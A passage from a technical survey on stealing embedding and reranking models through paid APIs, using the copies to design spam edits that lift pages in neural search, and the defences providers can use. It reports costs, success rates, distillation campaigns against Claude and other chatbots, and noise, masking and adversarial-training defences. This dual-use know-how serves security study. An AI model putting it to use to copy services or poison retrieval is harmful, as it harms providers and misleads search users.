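$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the service's vector and the student's for the $i$-th of $n$ texts. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when every pair of vectors points the same way. The thief needs no relevance labels or rankings, because a student that matches the vectors also matches the scores computed from them.

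The researchers estimated that OpenAI's vectors cost $88 and Cohere's $68. Training BERT-large took 268 hours, or about 11 days, on one rented graphics processor at $0.74 an hour, which added $198. The copy of OpenAI's model therefore cost $286 in total, and the copy of Cohere's cost $266.

The table gives nDCG@10 for the services and their BERT-large copies. The web queries, from TREC DL 2019 and 2020, resemble the training data. BEIR is a benchmark of search tasks in many other fields, such as medicine and finance.

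| Service | Web queries, original | Web queries, copy | BEIR, original | BEIR, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 71.1 | 71.8 | 52.8 | 47.1 |
| OpenAI | 71.7 | 68.8 | 52.5 | 46.7 |

The copy of Cohere's model matched the original on web queries, but it and the copy of OpenAI's model both lost almost 6 points on BEIR. A much cruder BERT-base copy of Cohere's model, trained on only 100,000 texts, still scored 67.5 on the web queries and cost about $9 in embeddings and computer time. A copy of OpenAI's model trained on the same number of texts scored 59.4.

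These are measures of quality, and a model can reach good quality without copying a commercial one. Tamber and colleagues cite an embedding model, built from BERT-base by Merrick and colleagues, that scored 55.1 on a benchmark similar to BEIR. Cohere's model scored 55.0 and OpenAI's scored 55.4.

### Which half of the copy is faithful

Mixing the two models is a better test of fidelity. Tamber and colleagues encoded queries with the copy and searched document vectors from the original service, then did the reverse. An independently trained model would fail this test completely because its vectors use unrelated coordinates. The scores are averages on BEIR.

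| Service | Original encodes both | Copy encodes queries | Copy encodes documents | Copy encodes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 52.8 | 51.9 | 47.3 | 47.1 |
| OpenAI | 52.5 | 47.4 | 49.7 | 46.7 |

The copies had clearly learned their teachers' coordinates, but with Cohere's model, almost all of the loss came from encoding documents. On FEVER, a task that matches factual claims with Wikipedia articles, the original scored 89.0. The score fell to 87.8 when the copy encoded the claims and to 71.7 when it encoded the articles. The copy is therefore more useful to a thief who only wants cheap searches of an existing index, which require encoding only queries, than to a spammer, who edits documents and so depends on the encodings that differ more from the original's on unfamiliar text.

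Shared coordinates also do not prove that two models share weaknesses. Wei and colleagues' guarantee for their attack on a dense retriever depends on the distance $\delta$ between the two models' vectors. For vectors of length 1 with cosine $c$, that distance is $\sqrt{2-2c}$. If an edit adds 0.30 to the copy's score, the corrected guarantee ensures a gain on the original only when $\delta$ is below 0.075, which means a cosine above 0.997. An attack can still succeed when the guarantee does not apply, but confirming that requires a test.

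Tamber and colleagues suggest that spammers could design passages on a stolen model and expect them to rank highly on the original, but they did not test this. A test would also need an independent surrogate for comparison, because documents that Qian designed on a public retriever already reached the top ten on Cohere's embed-v3 57.2% of the time. Passages designed on a stolen copy would have to beat that figure on the same questions to show that stealing the model helps.

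### Why Cohere's model was easier to copy

Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere's model started from a version of BERT, as their students did. Cohere publishes its tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces for the model, and it is the same type as BERT's. The model's 512-token limit and 1,024-number vectors also match BERT-large. OpenAI's model accepts 8,192 tokens, so it probably started from something else. Tamber and colleagues advise companies to start from a model that outsiders can't guess. They also note that Cohere had published its embeddings of MS MARCO and BEIR, which a thief could use as free training data.

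The shared starting model is a reasonable guess at the explanation, but there are only two services to compare. OpenAI's vectors are also three times as long as Cohere's. A linear map from 1,024 numbers to 3,072 can fill at most a third of the dimensions, which could limit the copy whatever OpenAI's model started from. Students built on a different language model would help to separate these explanations.

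If the shared starting point is the reason, a public retriever built on BERT might also be a good surrogate for Cohere's model, and an attacker could use it without stealing Cohere's model first.

Tamber and colleagues also trained one student on the concatenated vectors of both services. It averaged 57.7 on six test sets, compared with 56.7 for a copy of Cohere's model alone and 55.0 for a copy of OpenAI's. A student of two teachers may be a better product but a worse surrogate for either one, since it has to compromise between their quirks.

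### Copying with nonsense

An attacker doesn't necessarily need realistic text to copy a model. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019), Krishna, Tomar and colleagues copied BERT models that judged film reviews, compared pairs of sentences and answered questions. They trained the target models themselves and estimated the cost of querying them from Google's rates for similar services.

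In one experiment, attackers sent a film-review classifier 67,349 strings of random words and trained a fresh BERT on its answers. The queries cost about $62, and the copy classified real reviews with 90.1% accuracy, against 93.1% for the original. A copy of a sentence-comparison model reached only 76.3%, against 85.8% for the original, although its queries cost $388. Copies of both targets were slightly more accurate when the queries were sentences from Wikipedia instead of random words. Hiding the targets' probabilities lowered the accuracy of these Wikipedia-trained copies by less than a point.

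Krishna and colleagues' question-answering experiments provide the most interesting figures on inheritance. They trained five models on the same data, changing only the random seed, and measured how much the models' answers overlapped. They also measured the overlap between the original model and its copies, one trained on Wikipedia paragraphs with scrambled questions and another on paragraphs and questions made of random words.

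| Test questions | Overlap between independent models | Overlap between original and copy |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 90.4 | 86.6 (Wikipedia copy), 78.1 (random-word copy) |
| Scrambled questions on Wikipedia text | 53.0 | 59.2 (Wikipedia copy) |
| Random words | 41.2 | 50.5 (random-word copy) |

The copies resembled the original less than an independently trained model did on real questions, but more on nonsense, by about 6 points on the scrambled questions and 9 on the random words. Independent models agree on real questions because they all learned the right answers. Nonsense has no right answer, so a model can learn the original's arbitrary choices only from the original.

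This suggests that a thief who wants to know how a model treats strange text should train the copy on strange text. In the egg example, a thief using only natural pages could never learn how the teacher responds to the invisible character. However, Krishna and colleagues compared the models' answers rather than attacks on them, and even the copy trained on random words gave answers that overlapped with the original's by only about half on new examples of the same kind.

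Purely random pairs would probably be a poor choice for a reranker because almost all of them are irrelevant and would get similar low scores. Krishna and colleagues had a related problem with the sentence comparisons. They would have learned too little from unrelated sentences, so they made the second sentence by replacing three words of the first. A thief could similarly make queries from a passage's own words.

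### What copying a reranker would cost

To copy a reranker, a thief has to pay for every pair of query and document. Schlatt and colleagues' student models, after training on public labels, needed 10,000 queries with 100 passages each, so a thief using the same amount of data would pay for a million pairs.

Cohere charged $0.10 per million tokens for embeddings in 2024, so the $68 bill corresponds to about 74 tokens per MS MARCO text. If a query and passage together contain 100 tokens, a million pairs contain 100 million tokens. The table uses the embedding price, a price 20 times higher, and an invented price per request.

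| Assumed price of the reranker | Cost of a million scored pairs |
|---|---|
| $0.10 per million tokens, as for embeddings | $10 |
| $2 per million tokens | $200 |
| $2 per 1,000 requests, with 100 passages in each | $20 |

Training would add little to the cost. Tamber and colleagues needed about 20 hours to train on 400,000 texts, which comes to $15 at their rate. An attacker could afford the copy even if the real price were several times the highest in the table.

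But an attacker could instead use the same million scores to test 50 edits directly on each of 20,000 pages, so the copy would save money only if they had more pages than that.

### Google's planted search results

A company can also learn from a rival's rankings without sending it any queries. In 2011 Google accused Microsoft of copying its search results in Bing, citing a test in which Google had planted results. Search Engine Land reported in *Google: Bing Is Cheating, Copying Our Search Results* that Google wrote code to let it choose the top result for about 100 made-up queries. Few people, if any, would ever type these queries, and neither search engine had good matches for them before the test.

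Google planted results for queries such as "hiybbprqag", choosing pages that did not contain the queries and had no links connecting them to the queries. In an account reprinted by CBS News, Google compared these results to marked banknotes. It gave 20 engineers laptops with a fresh copy of Windows and Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer 8, and the engineers typed the queries into Google and clicked on the planted results. According to Google's statement in ITPro's *Microsoft and Google squabble over copy claims*, some of those results began to appear in Bing within a couple of weeks.

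In Bing's *Setting the record straight*, Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi flatly denied that Bing copied any competitor's results. He wrote that anonymous records of what consenting customers clicked on were one of more than a thousand inputs to Bing's ranking. He also called Google's test a form of click fraud. Another Microsoft executive, Harry Shum, called the click records "a small piece" of those inputs in a post quoted by The Noisy Channel (2011).

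The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Google showed that its results could reach Bing through users' clicks, and Microsoft did not deny using those clicks. In *My thoughts on this week's debate*, Cutts argued Google's side but accepted that only Microsoft knew how heavily Bing weighted the clicks. He published seven pairs of matching screenshots, and commenters on the post put the successes at seven to nine of the 100 queries. Bing had almost no other data for a made-up word, so a few clicks could decide the result, whereas the same clicks would compete with many other inputs for an ordinary query.

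Cutts also cited a Microsoft research paper on spelling correction. Its researchers had worked out how search engines' URLs record a click on a suggested spelling, and collected about 3 million corrections from three months of browser logs. Cutts read this as deliberate extraction from Google. The data came from users' browsers, so per-customer query limits would not have stopped the collection.

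Bing did inherit errors from Google in a narrow sense, because it returned irrelevant pages that Google had placed first. But Google's engineers had inserted those errors by hand and made the clicks that passed them to Bing. They did not test whether a doctored page that fooled Google's ranking would also fool Bing's.

### Reported copying of chatbots

The largest reported cases of copying involve general-purpose language models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese firms of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* gave higher figures seven months later.

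| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | over 151 million, May to July | September 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 23 million, May to July | September 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July | September 2026 |

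Other companies have made similar complaints. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to copy the reasoning of its Gemini model. On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Also in September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on distillation.

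China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The counts come from the accusers, who rely partly on account records that outsiders can't examine.

If the counts are roughly right, large companies consider copying a model through its API worth a lot of effort. But they wanted abilities such as coding and reasoning, and did not need a copy that reproduced Claude's mistakes. None of the accusers reports testing an attack designed on a copy against the original.

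Anthropic reports from its own research that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous abilities even when the training exchanges contain little about the relevant subjects. It also states that Claude's safeguards do not transfer. If so, a copy of Claude would be of little use for practising attacks on those safeguards, because it wouldn't have them. A copy of a hardened ranker could similarly lack the original's defences, though Khaled and colleagues found that copied image classifiers kept some of their originals' robustness.

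The traffic needed to copy a retrieval service would be much harder to recognise than the traffic Anthropic noticed, in which the prompts were repetitive and concentrated on a few valuable skills. Ordinary customers of an embedding service send it millions of documents so they can search them, and a thief using Tamber and colleagues' method would look much like one of these customers. A watermark in the vectors might identify the copy later, if the owner could query it.

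### What providers forbid

OpenAI does not allow customers to use its outputs to build "imitation frontier AI models", according to a February 2026 memo quoted in The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*. It accepts that distillation has legitimate uses. Google regards model extraction as a breach of its terms that may lead to takedowns and legal action, according to TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts*. Anthropic says the campaigns it reported in February broke its terms of service and its limits on which countries may use Claude.

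These statements concern large language models. A small BERT model trained on embeddings hardly imitates a frontier model, so OpenAI's sentence alone doesn't settle whether a customer may train the small model. Terms of service can give a provider grounds to close an account or sue a rival whose product came from its outputs, but they are less useful against a spammer who keeps the copy private and publishes only the doctored pages.

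### From a component to a search engine

A perfect copy of a reranker or an embedding model is still only a copy of one component. In a large search engine, the neural score is one input among many, and other inputs may include links, clicks and the age of a page. Suppose the engine computes a final score of

$$F = w\,s + (1-w)\,r$$

where $s$ is the neural score, $r$ sums up everything else, and $w$ is the weight on the neural score. In the egg example, give the recipe an $r$ of 7, the note on keeping eggs 5 and the saucepan advertisement 2. The edit has already raised the advertisement's neural score to 8.5, the highest of the three. With $w = 0.3$, the final scores are 7.3 for the recipe, 5.0 for the note and 3.95 for the advertisement, which stays last. The advertisement passes the note only when $w$ is above 0.46, and the recipe only when it is above 0.91.

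It is hard to infer $w$ from the number of inputs because one input could matter as much as the other 999 together, as the statistician Nate Silver pointed out in a remark Cutts quoted. The same weight may also have more effect on some queries than on others. Few people have clicked on or linked to pages for a rare query, so the other inputs differ little between candidates and the neural score may decide the order. An attacker with a copied component would probably do best on such queries, as Google's engineers did with their made-up words, but fewer people would see the result.

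Combining the success and detection rates from *Order-Disorder* suggests that edits made using a copy of the ranker may be no better than putting the query in front of the passage. This may hold even against a spam filter, which should favour the copy's subtler edits. If the filter catches successful and unsuccessful edits equally often, about 16% of passages with the query in front would both reach MiniLM's top 50 and escape the filter, compared with about 9% of those edited using a copy. At the stricter threshold, the rates are almost equal, at 1.6% and 1.4%. A copy would help only if its edits were more effective or the filter more discriminating.

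The engine also changes while the attacker works. In Yu-An Liu and colleagues' simulation, retraining the ranker more than halved the attack's success, even though the attacker kept updating the copy. An attacker with enough resources can follow a new model quickly. Anthropic reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. On one rented processor, each new copy of an embedding model would take 11 days, as it did for Tamber and colleagues. Embedding models may be easier to keep up with, because an owner who replaces one has to compute new vectors for the whole collection, and may put that off.

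A copied model also doesn't come with the documents it ranks. The thief can collect the current top results and score them on the copy, but a new page may enter the results before the engine indexes the thief's edited page. The thief also has to guess how the engine splits long pages into passages. A sentence added at the start of a page may work when the page is scored whole, but do nothing if the engine puts it in a separate passage from the text it was meant to promote.

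The gap is much narrower in small systems, such as a company chatbot that looks up answers using little more than a purchased embedding model and reranker. The neural scores may decide almost everything there, and a faithful copy of the two models would come close to copying the whole system. But an attacker who knows which models the company bought can usually buy access to them too, and test each edit on the originals.

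## Tests of defences for retrieval providers

To attack a ranker through a copy, an attacker must make the copy, find page edits that work on both the copy and the original, and get the edited pages past any protection built into the ranking. A provider can interfere at each step. Most published defences try to spoil the copy, and researchers usually judge them by how accurate the copy is. Accuracy matters to a provider worried about a rival product, but a spammer may still be able to use a poor copy to attack the original.

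### Hiding scores

He and colleagues measured both the accuracy of the copy and the success of attacks designed on it. They protected their BERT text classifiers by returning only the chosen label, or by adding random noise to the probabilities. These are the results on AG News:

| What the service returned | Service's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Attacks that fooled the service |
|---|---|---|---|
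| Exact probabilities | 94.5% | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| Label only | 94.5% | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| Probabilities with moderate noise | 94.3% | 90.2% | 35.4% |
| Probabilities with heavy noise | 76.4% | 89.0% | 20.0% |

Hiding the probabilities barely affected the copy's accuracy but cut the attack's success by 14.5 percentage points. On the other three datasets, it cut success by 8 to 14 points. A copy therefore seems to learn something about the original's weaknesses from the probabilities that it doesn't learn from labels. The copy may also have become a worse surrogate for any target. He and colleagues could have checked this by trying the attacks on an unrelated classifier.

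Heavy noise hurt honest customers more than the thief, whose copy ended up more accurate than the service. The noise varied at random from text to text, so training averaged much of it out. The noisy service mislabelled 23.6% of ordinary texts, so the 20.0% figure can hardly be its error rate on altered ones. He and colleagues probably attacked the classifier without its noise, or counted only texts it had labelled correctly before they were altered.

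Moderate noise seems worthwhile on AG News, where it lowered the service's accuracy by only 0.2 points, but on one set of reviews the attack's success rose slightly, from 48.6% to 49.7%. Hiding the probabilities was more reliable, though customers could no longer use them to pick out doubtful cases.

The equivalent for a reranking service is to return the order without the scores. Customers could still sort their results but could no longer discard everything below a chosen score. A thief could no longer train a copy with Margin-MSE, which needs the exact differences between scores, but the attack in *Order-Disorder* used a copy trained on ordered lists alone. A thief could also submit each document with the same 99 reference passages and use its position among them as a rough score.

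### Adding noise to scores

A provider that wants to keep selling scores can add noise only for customers it suspects of copying. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose how much noise to add. The method adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of the model's raw scores. The same $\sigma$ can greatly reduce one model's accuracy and hardly affect another's, so they divide it by $S$, the median gap between the model's two highest scores. A single test on ordinary data then gives the noise needed to lower accuracy to a chosen level. On average, the accuracy they measured was within about 1% of the target.

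The copying test used a ResNet-110 that sorts images into 100 classes. The attacker trained copies on this model's noisy scores for 25,000 images outside the model's training set. The table gives accuracy on new images when the noise reduced the service to 95%, 85% or 75% of its normal accuracy.

| Model | No noise | 95% | 85% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The service | 64.0 | 60.7 | 54.3 | 47.2 |
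| ResNet-56 copy | 59.7 | 57.8 | 54.2 | 49.3 |
| ResNet-110 copy | 61.0 | 59.5 | 55.1 | 50.2 |
| VGG-16 copy | 60.1 | 60.2 | 56.3 | 51.5 |

At the strongest setting, the copies lost 9 to 11 points but were still more accurate than the service they copied. Wang and colleagues also distilled three smaller language models from a seven-billion-parameter model that answered multiple-choice questions. Without noise, the smaller models gained 3 to 7 points. At the 75% setting, the smallest still gained 2 points, while the other two ended slightly below where they started.

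A thief can counter the noise by sending each query $M$ times and averaging the answers, which divides the variance of the noise by $M$. In a separate run at the 75% setting, the copy's accuracy rose from 50.0% with one query per image to 56.9% with four and 60.4% with sixteen, almost the 60.5% it reached without noise. The provider can prevent this by always adding the same noise to the same input, which held the copy at 50.3% even with sixteen queries. The thief would then have to send slightly different versions of each input.

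Noise is harder to hide in a ranking, because a large enough error changes the order. If two documents' scores differ by $\Delta$, the chance that they stay in the right order is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the egg example the recipe scores 8.0 and the note on keeping eggs 5.0. With $\sigma = 1$ they stay in order 98% of the time, and with $\sigma = 3$ only 76%. Noise strong enough to mislead a thief about such a gap would also give many customers the wrong first result.

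Wang and colleagues did not test attacks designed using the copies, and state that Caliber does not control properties such as robustness. The results of He and colleagues suggest that noise can reduce transfer, but not reliably.

### Teachers built to mislead students

A provider can also train the model itself to be a bad teacher. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, call such a model a nasty teacher. It learns to give the right answer while spreading its remaining probability over misleading alternatives. Its loss is

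$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}(p_T, y) - \omega\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_A)$$

The first term penalises the teacher's probabilities $p_T$ for disagreeing with the correct label $y$, and the second rewards them for differing from the probabilities $p_A$ of an ordinary model. The weight $\omega$ sets the size of the reward. The temperature $\tau$ flattens the probabilities in the second term so that less likely classes count for more.

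On CIFAR-100, making a ResNet-18 teacher nasty lowered its accuracy only from 77.44% to 77.42%. A ShuffleNetV2 student reached 71.2% without a teacher, 74.2% with the ordinary teacher and 64.5% with the nasty one. A MobileNetV2 student of the nasty teacher reached only 3.5%. The teacher's own drop in accuracy varied, reaching 2.6 points for one network on a harder dataset.

A nasty teacher's top prediction is still usually right, so a thief could ignore the other probabilities and train on the labels. In He and colleagues' experiment, a copy trained only on labels was nearly as accurate as one trained on exact probabilities. *Distilling the Undistillable* (Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues, 2022) reported two ways around the defence, which improved what students learned from nasty teachers by up to 68.63%. It also explored a stronger version of the defence.

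Work on the idea continues with language models. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) describes versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B adjusted to mislead much smaller students. On most tests, the adjusted teachers scored about the same as before or slightly higher. For example, Gemma's score on one mathematics test rose from 0.639 to 0.649.

A provider has less room to add misleading information to a ranker's output, because the ranker gives each document one score and that score fixes the order. The provider could distort the gaps between scores without changing the order, but this wouldn't affect a model that a thief trained only on the order.

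### Watching query patterns

A provider that adds noise only for suspected thieves must first detect them. In *Defense Against Model Extraction Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe earlier detectors, built for classifiers, that look for queries unlike normal traffic. They argue that a thief can easily avoid these detectors by changing the pattern of queries, but they did not test this. A thief who copies an embedding service with ordinary web text, as Tamber and colleagues did, would not need to change the queries to avoid such detectors.

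Wang and colleagues make a similar point about volume. Busy customers also send many queries, and a thief can spread the work over several accounts. Even a good detector would mostly flag honest customers, because thieves are rare. If 10 of a service's 100,000 customers are thieves, a detector that catches 90% of thieves and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 9 thieves and about 1,000 honest customers.

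Banning all 1,000 of those customers would be unacceptable, which is one reason to add noise instead. But at the 75% setting, they would lose a quarter of the accuracy they paid for. Customers who read every score would notice the change at milder settings than those who read only the top answer.

Monitoring may be more useful against direct attacks on the service. Someone who submits hundreds of slightly different versions of one saucepan advertisement is easier to detect than someone who sends a varied collection of passages. But an attacker with a good copy of the ranker can test those versions privately, where the provider can't see them.

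### Why a search engine cannot hide its ordering

A search engine can't withhold its ranking the way a classification service can withhold its probabilities, because the ranking is what people use it for. An ordered list of results is enough to train a copy.

Shortening the list of results leaves a thief fewer pairs to train on, but the thief can make up for that. By submitting the returned documents as new queries, SentAttack did as well with only ten results per query as it did with a long list. A web search engine could refuse whole documents as queries without affecting many users, but a thief could then send a sentence from each document instead.

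The engine could also shuffle its results, for example by swapping the first two in 20% of its answers. A thief who sends the same query nine times and takes the majority order will still recover the right order 98% of the time. If the engine always makes the same swaps for the same query, the thief can reword the query.

Zhang and colleagues tested GRO, a more careful way of altering lists, on recommender systems, which suggest films or games based on a user's earlier choices. During training, GRO distils a practice student from the recommender's lists and calculates which items, placed in which positions, would most increase the student's loss. It then trains the recommender to move those items towards those positions while still making good recommendations. Because a ranked list has no gradient, GRO represents the list as a grid of zeros and ones, with a row for each position and a column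 for each item, and calculates the gradient of the student's loss with respect to each cell.

The thief queried the recommender with 3,000 invented histories and received 100 ranked items for each. On two collections of film ratings, GRO degraded the thief's copies more than shuffling or reversing the lists did, and it damaged the recommendations less. On a collection of game purchases, GRO damaged the recommendations slightly more than the simpler methods, but those methods gave no protection, and some copies trained on shuffled or reversed lists did as well as the original or better. GRO also worked when the copy had a different architecture from the practice student.

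Zhang and colleagues present these results only in charts and did not test attacks designed using the copies. Recommenders also have more freedom in what they return than search engines do, since many films may suit the same viewer while a factual query may have one best page. *LLM4MEA* (2025) cites GRO as a defence for recommenders but calls research on attacks and defences in that field insufficient.

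### Small models that a provider publishes

Some companies keep their best model behind an API and publish a smaller version for phones or private servers. An attacker can then use the smaller version to attack the larger one, without having to steal a model first. *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) measured how much this helps the attacker, using 19 pairs of image classifiers. The table shows the results for a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10.

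Transfer here is the accuracy the target lost to attacks designed on the attacker's model, divided by the accuracy it lost to white-box attacks. In a second kind of attack, the attacker also queried the target up to 4,000 times per image, guided by the gradients of the attacker's model. The last two columns give the average number of queries and the share of images that fooled the target.

| Model the attacker holds | Transfer | Queries | Success with queries |
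|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3,047 | 28% |
| ResNet50, trained independently | 0.66 | 864 | 82% |
| The target with its weights rounded to 8 bits | 1.00 | 14 | 100% |
| The target with about half its weights removed | 1.00 | 15 | 100% |
| ResNet18, distilled from the target | 0.70 | 752 | 85% |
| NASNet, distilled from the target | 0.40 | 1,713 | 62% |
| NASNet, trained independently | 0.46 | 1,486 | 67% |

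Rounding or removing weights leaves essentially the same model, so publishing the result gives attackers white-box access. Publishing a distilled model reveals far less, since the distilled NASNet was no better a surrogate than an independently trained one, although it was also about 3 points less accurate. These are among the few controlled results for attacks built on a student and used against its teacher, as someone who had stolen a model would do, and they show no sign of teacher-specific transfer. Hong and colleagues conclude that distillation often helps the attacker, citing the distilled ResNet18, but they did not train an independent ResNet18 for comparison.

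Here too, the measured benefit of the distilled model depends on the control. The success rate was 85% with the distilled ResNet18, compared with 28% with no model and 82% with an independent ResNet50.

Hong and colleagues also tested two commercial services that produce a server model and a small one together. The small model from Amazon's SageMaker Edge behaved exactly like the large one, and attacks succeeded nearly every time with fewer than 20 queries. The small model from Google's AutoML hardly helped attackers, who fooled the server on 20% of images with it and 23% without it. But that model's file format hid the gradients, so the researchers had to approximate them, and a more determined attacker might do better.

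Their defence trains the small model further so that its gradients differ from the large model's. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\cos\big(\nabla_x f_{\text{small}},\, \nabla_x f_{\text{large}}\big)$$

This cosine determines how much of an attack transfers. Hong and colleagues also found that the similarity of two models' gradients predicted transfer better than the similarity of their outputs. The table compares the small models before and after this extra training.

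| Small model | Accuracy | Transfer | Success with queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights, CIFAR-10 | 91% → 91% | 1.00 → 0.31 | 100% → 74% |
| Half the weights removed, CIFAR-10 | 88% → 91% | 1.00 → 0.46 | 100% → 81% |
| Distilled ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 88% → 84% | 0.70 → 0.37 | 85% → 43% |
| Distilled NASNet, CIFAR-10 | 82% → 88% | 0.40 → 0.41 | 62% → 78% |
| 8-bit weights, ImageNet | 76% → 73% | 1.00 → 0.91 | 100% → 97% |

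On CIFAR-10, the defence helped most where the small model had been the most effective surrogate, but it made little difference on ImageNet's larger photographs. Adding the penalty during distillation, instead of afterwards, made the ResNet18 a better surrogate, with a transfer of 0.85. Transfer also varied greatly with the strength of the penalty. In a test on a full-size copy, it was 1.00 with $\lambda = 0.1$, 0.09 with $\lambda = 1$ and 0.86 with $\lambda = 10$.

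If a published model is a poor guide for attacks, an attacker can easily use an unrelated public model instead, so the defence can't lower the risk below the level that model already poses. The penalty is lowest when the gradients point in opposite directions, so an attacker could also try stepping the other way. Penalising the absolute value of the cosine would remove this weakness.

These tests used only images, but the lesson about compressed weights should hold for text. A company that sells access to a large reranker should not publish the same network with rounded or missing weights unless it accepts white-box attacks on the original. It is safer to release a small reranker distilled into a different architecture, and safer still to train that reranker from a different base model and on different data, though this costs more and may make it less accurate. Before release, the company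 could design attacks on the small reranker and on an unrelated public one, and compare how often each set fools the large one.

To hinder thieves who train their own copy, Tamber and colleagues advise embedding companies to choose a base model that is hard to guess and to withhold details that would reveal it, such as the tokenizer. They did not test this advice. Withholding the tokenizer would inconvenience customers, who use it to check a text's length before paying to send it. A thief could respond by training a small student from each of several public models and keeping the one that copied best. The same purchased vectors could be used to train every student, and training a BERT-base student on 100,000 texts took only about six hours.

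### Averaging over masked documents

A provider can protect its results without preventing copying, by making its own ranker resist edited documents. If an edit doesn't raise a document in the provider's ranking, the attack fails whether the attacker found the edit using a stolen copy, a public ranker or luck. The strongest protection would be certified robustness, a proof that no edit below a certain size can lift a document into the top results. Such a proof would hold even against an attacker with a perfect copy of the ranker.

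Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RobustMask*, aim for such a guarantee by hiding random words. Their ranker makes many versions of a document, each with a different random selection of words masked, scores them all and averages the scores. An edit can only affect the versions in which at least one edited word is still visible. If the document has $T$ words, the attacker changes $R$ of them and each version keeps $k$, the affected share is

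$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{T-R}{k}\Big/\binom{T}{k}$$

If an attacker changes three words in a 58-word passage, the average length in MS MARCO, and the ranker masks 90% of the words, keeping six, the edit affects 28% of the masked versions. If the ranker masks 30%, keeping 41, the edit affects 98%. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the edit can raise the average score by at most 0.28 with 90% masking and 0.98 with 30% masking.

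However, the published guarantee is stronger than this argument justifies. It mistakenly multiplies the bound by $1/\binom{T}{k}$, the probability of drawing any one mask, which the average already includes. For example, suppose a document has two words and each version keeps one of them. If changing the first word raises the score of the version that keeps it from 0 to 1, the average rises by 0.5, but the published bound allows at most 0.25. Liu and colleagues also estimate one term from sampled masks instead of from the worst wording an attacker could choose.

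They report certifying more than 20% of the top ten candidates against changes to 30% of their words. With the corrected bound and 90% masking, changing 17 of a document's 58 words affects 89% of its masked versions. Certifying a ranking against that edit could require a gap of 0.89 between the scores of neighbouring documents, when the maximum score is 1, so the certified figures are not reliable.

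The tests with real attacks are better evidence. Their percentages are labelled as defence success in the captions but discussed as attack success in the text, so a lower percentage means a better defence. PAT is the attack from *Order-Disorder*, and keyword stuffing puts the query in front of the passage.

| BERT reranker | Keyword stuffing, top 10 | PRADA, top 10 | PAT, top 10 | PAT, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
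| No defence | 92.9% | 78.6% | 29.3% | 24.4% |
| Adversarial training on PAT | 57.1% | 31.0% | 26.8% | 17.7% |
| RobustMask, 60% masked | 33.3% | 33.3% | 14.6% | 26.8% |
| RobustMask, 90% masked | 11.9% | 23.8% | 9.8% | 24.4% |

Masking greatly reduced the success of keyword stuffing, an attack that needs no copy of the ranker. It also reduced how often PAT got documents into the top ten, but not into the top 20. The percentages appear to be shares of only 41 or 42 attacks, so a difference of a few points means little. With 90% masking, no attack reached the top ten of the dense retriever BGE, but this could also happen if BGE no longer processed documents properly.

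Ranking quality fell only slightly at lower levels of masking. On MS MARCO, MRR@10 fell from 34.3 to 34.1 with 60% masked, compared with 31.9 for CertDR, an earlier certified method that averages over synonym swaps. The extra computation is a bigger drawback. Liu and colleagues averaged over 50 to 200 versions of each document. At the speed of the reranker that Hofstätter and colleagues timed, scoring 50 versions of 100 passages would take almost five seconds.

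An attacker would probably respond by changing more words, since a message repeated throughout a page would remain partly visible in most versions. The defence is better suited to small edits. In *One Word is Enough*, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) used white-box access to attack BERT and monoT5 rerankers by inserting or replacing a single word related to the query. They succeeded up to 91% of the time while changing fewer than two tokens per document on average. In the 58-word passage with 90% masked, one changed word would affect only about 10% of the versions.

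### Training rankers on attacks

Adversarial training does not require scoring each document many times. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained a BERT-based dense retriever and a reranker built on Qwen3-0.6B, using several kinds of altered text together with small changes to the word vectors. The training penalised each model whenever it scored an altered passage higher than it should.

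For the first three attacks in the table, success meant lifting an irrelevant passage to first place. The number of steps is an average that counts each failure as 512, the maximum.

| Attack | Retriever, ordinary training | Retriever, combined training | Reranker, ordinary training | Reranker, combined training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and moved words | 99.7%, 63 steps | 93.5%, 163 steps | 94.2%, 122 steps | 80.8%, 273 steps |
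| Tokens chosen by gradient | 100%, 16 steps | 100%, 24 steps | 97.9%, 62 steps | 94.5%, 151 steps |
| Words that fit the context | 100%, 34 steps | 100%, 44 steps | 93.8%, 88 steps | 92.4%, 116 steps |
| Unrelated sentence added | 31.2% | 10.4% | 21.1% | 0.3% |
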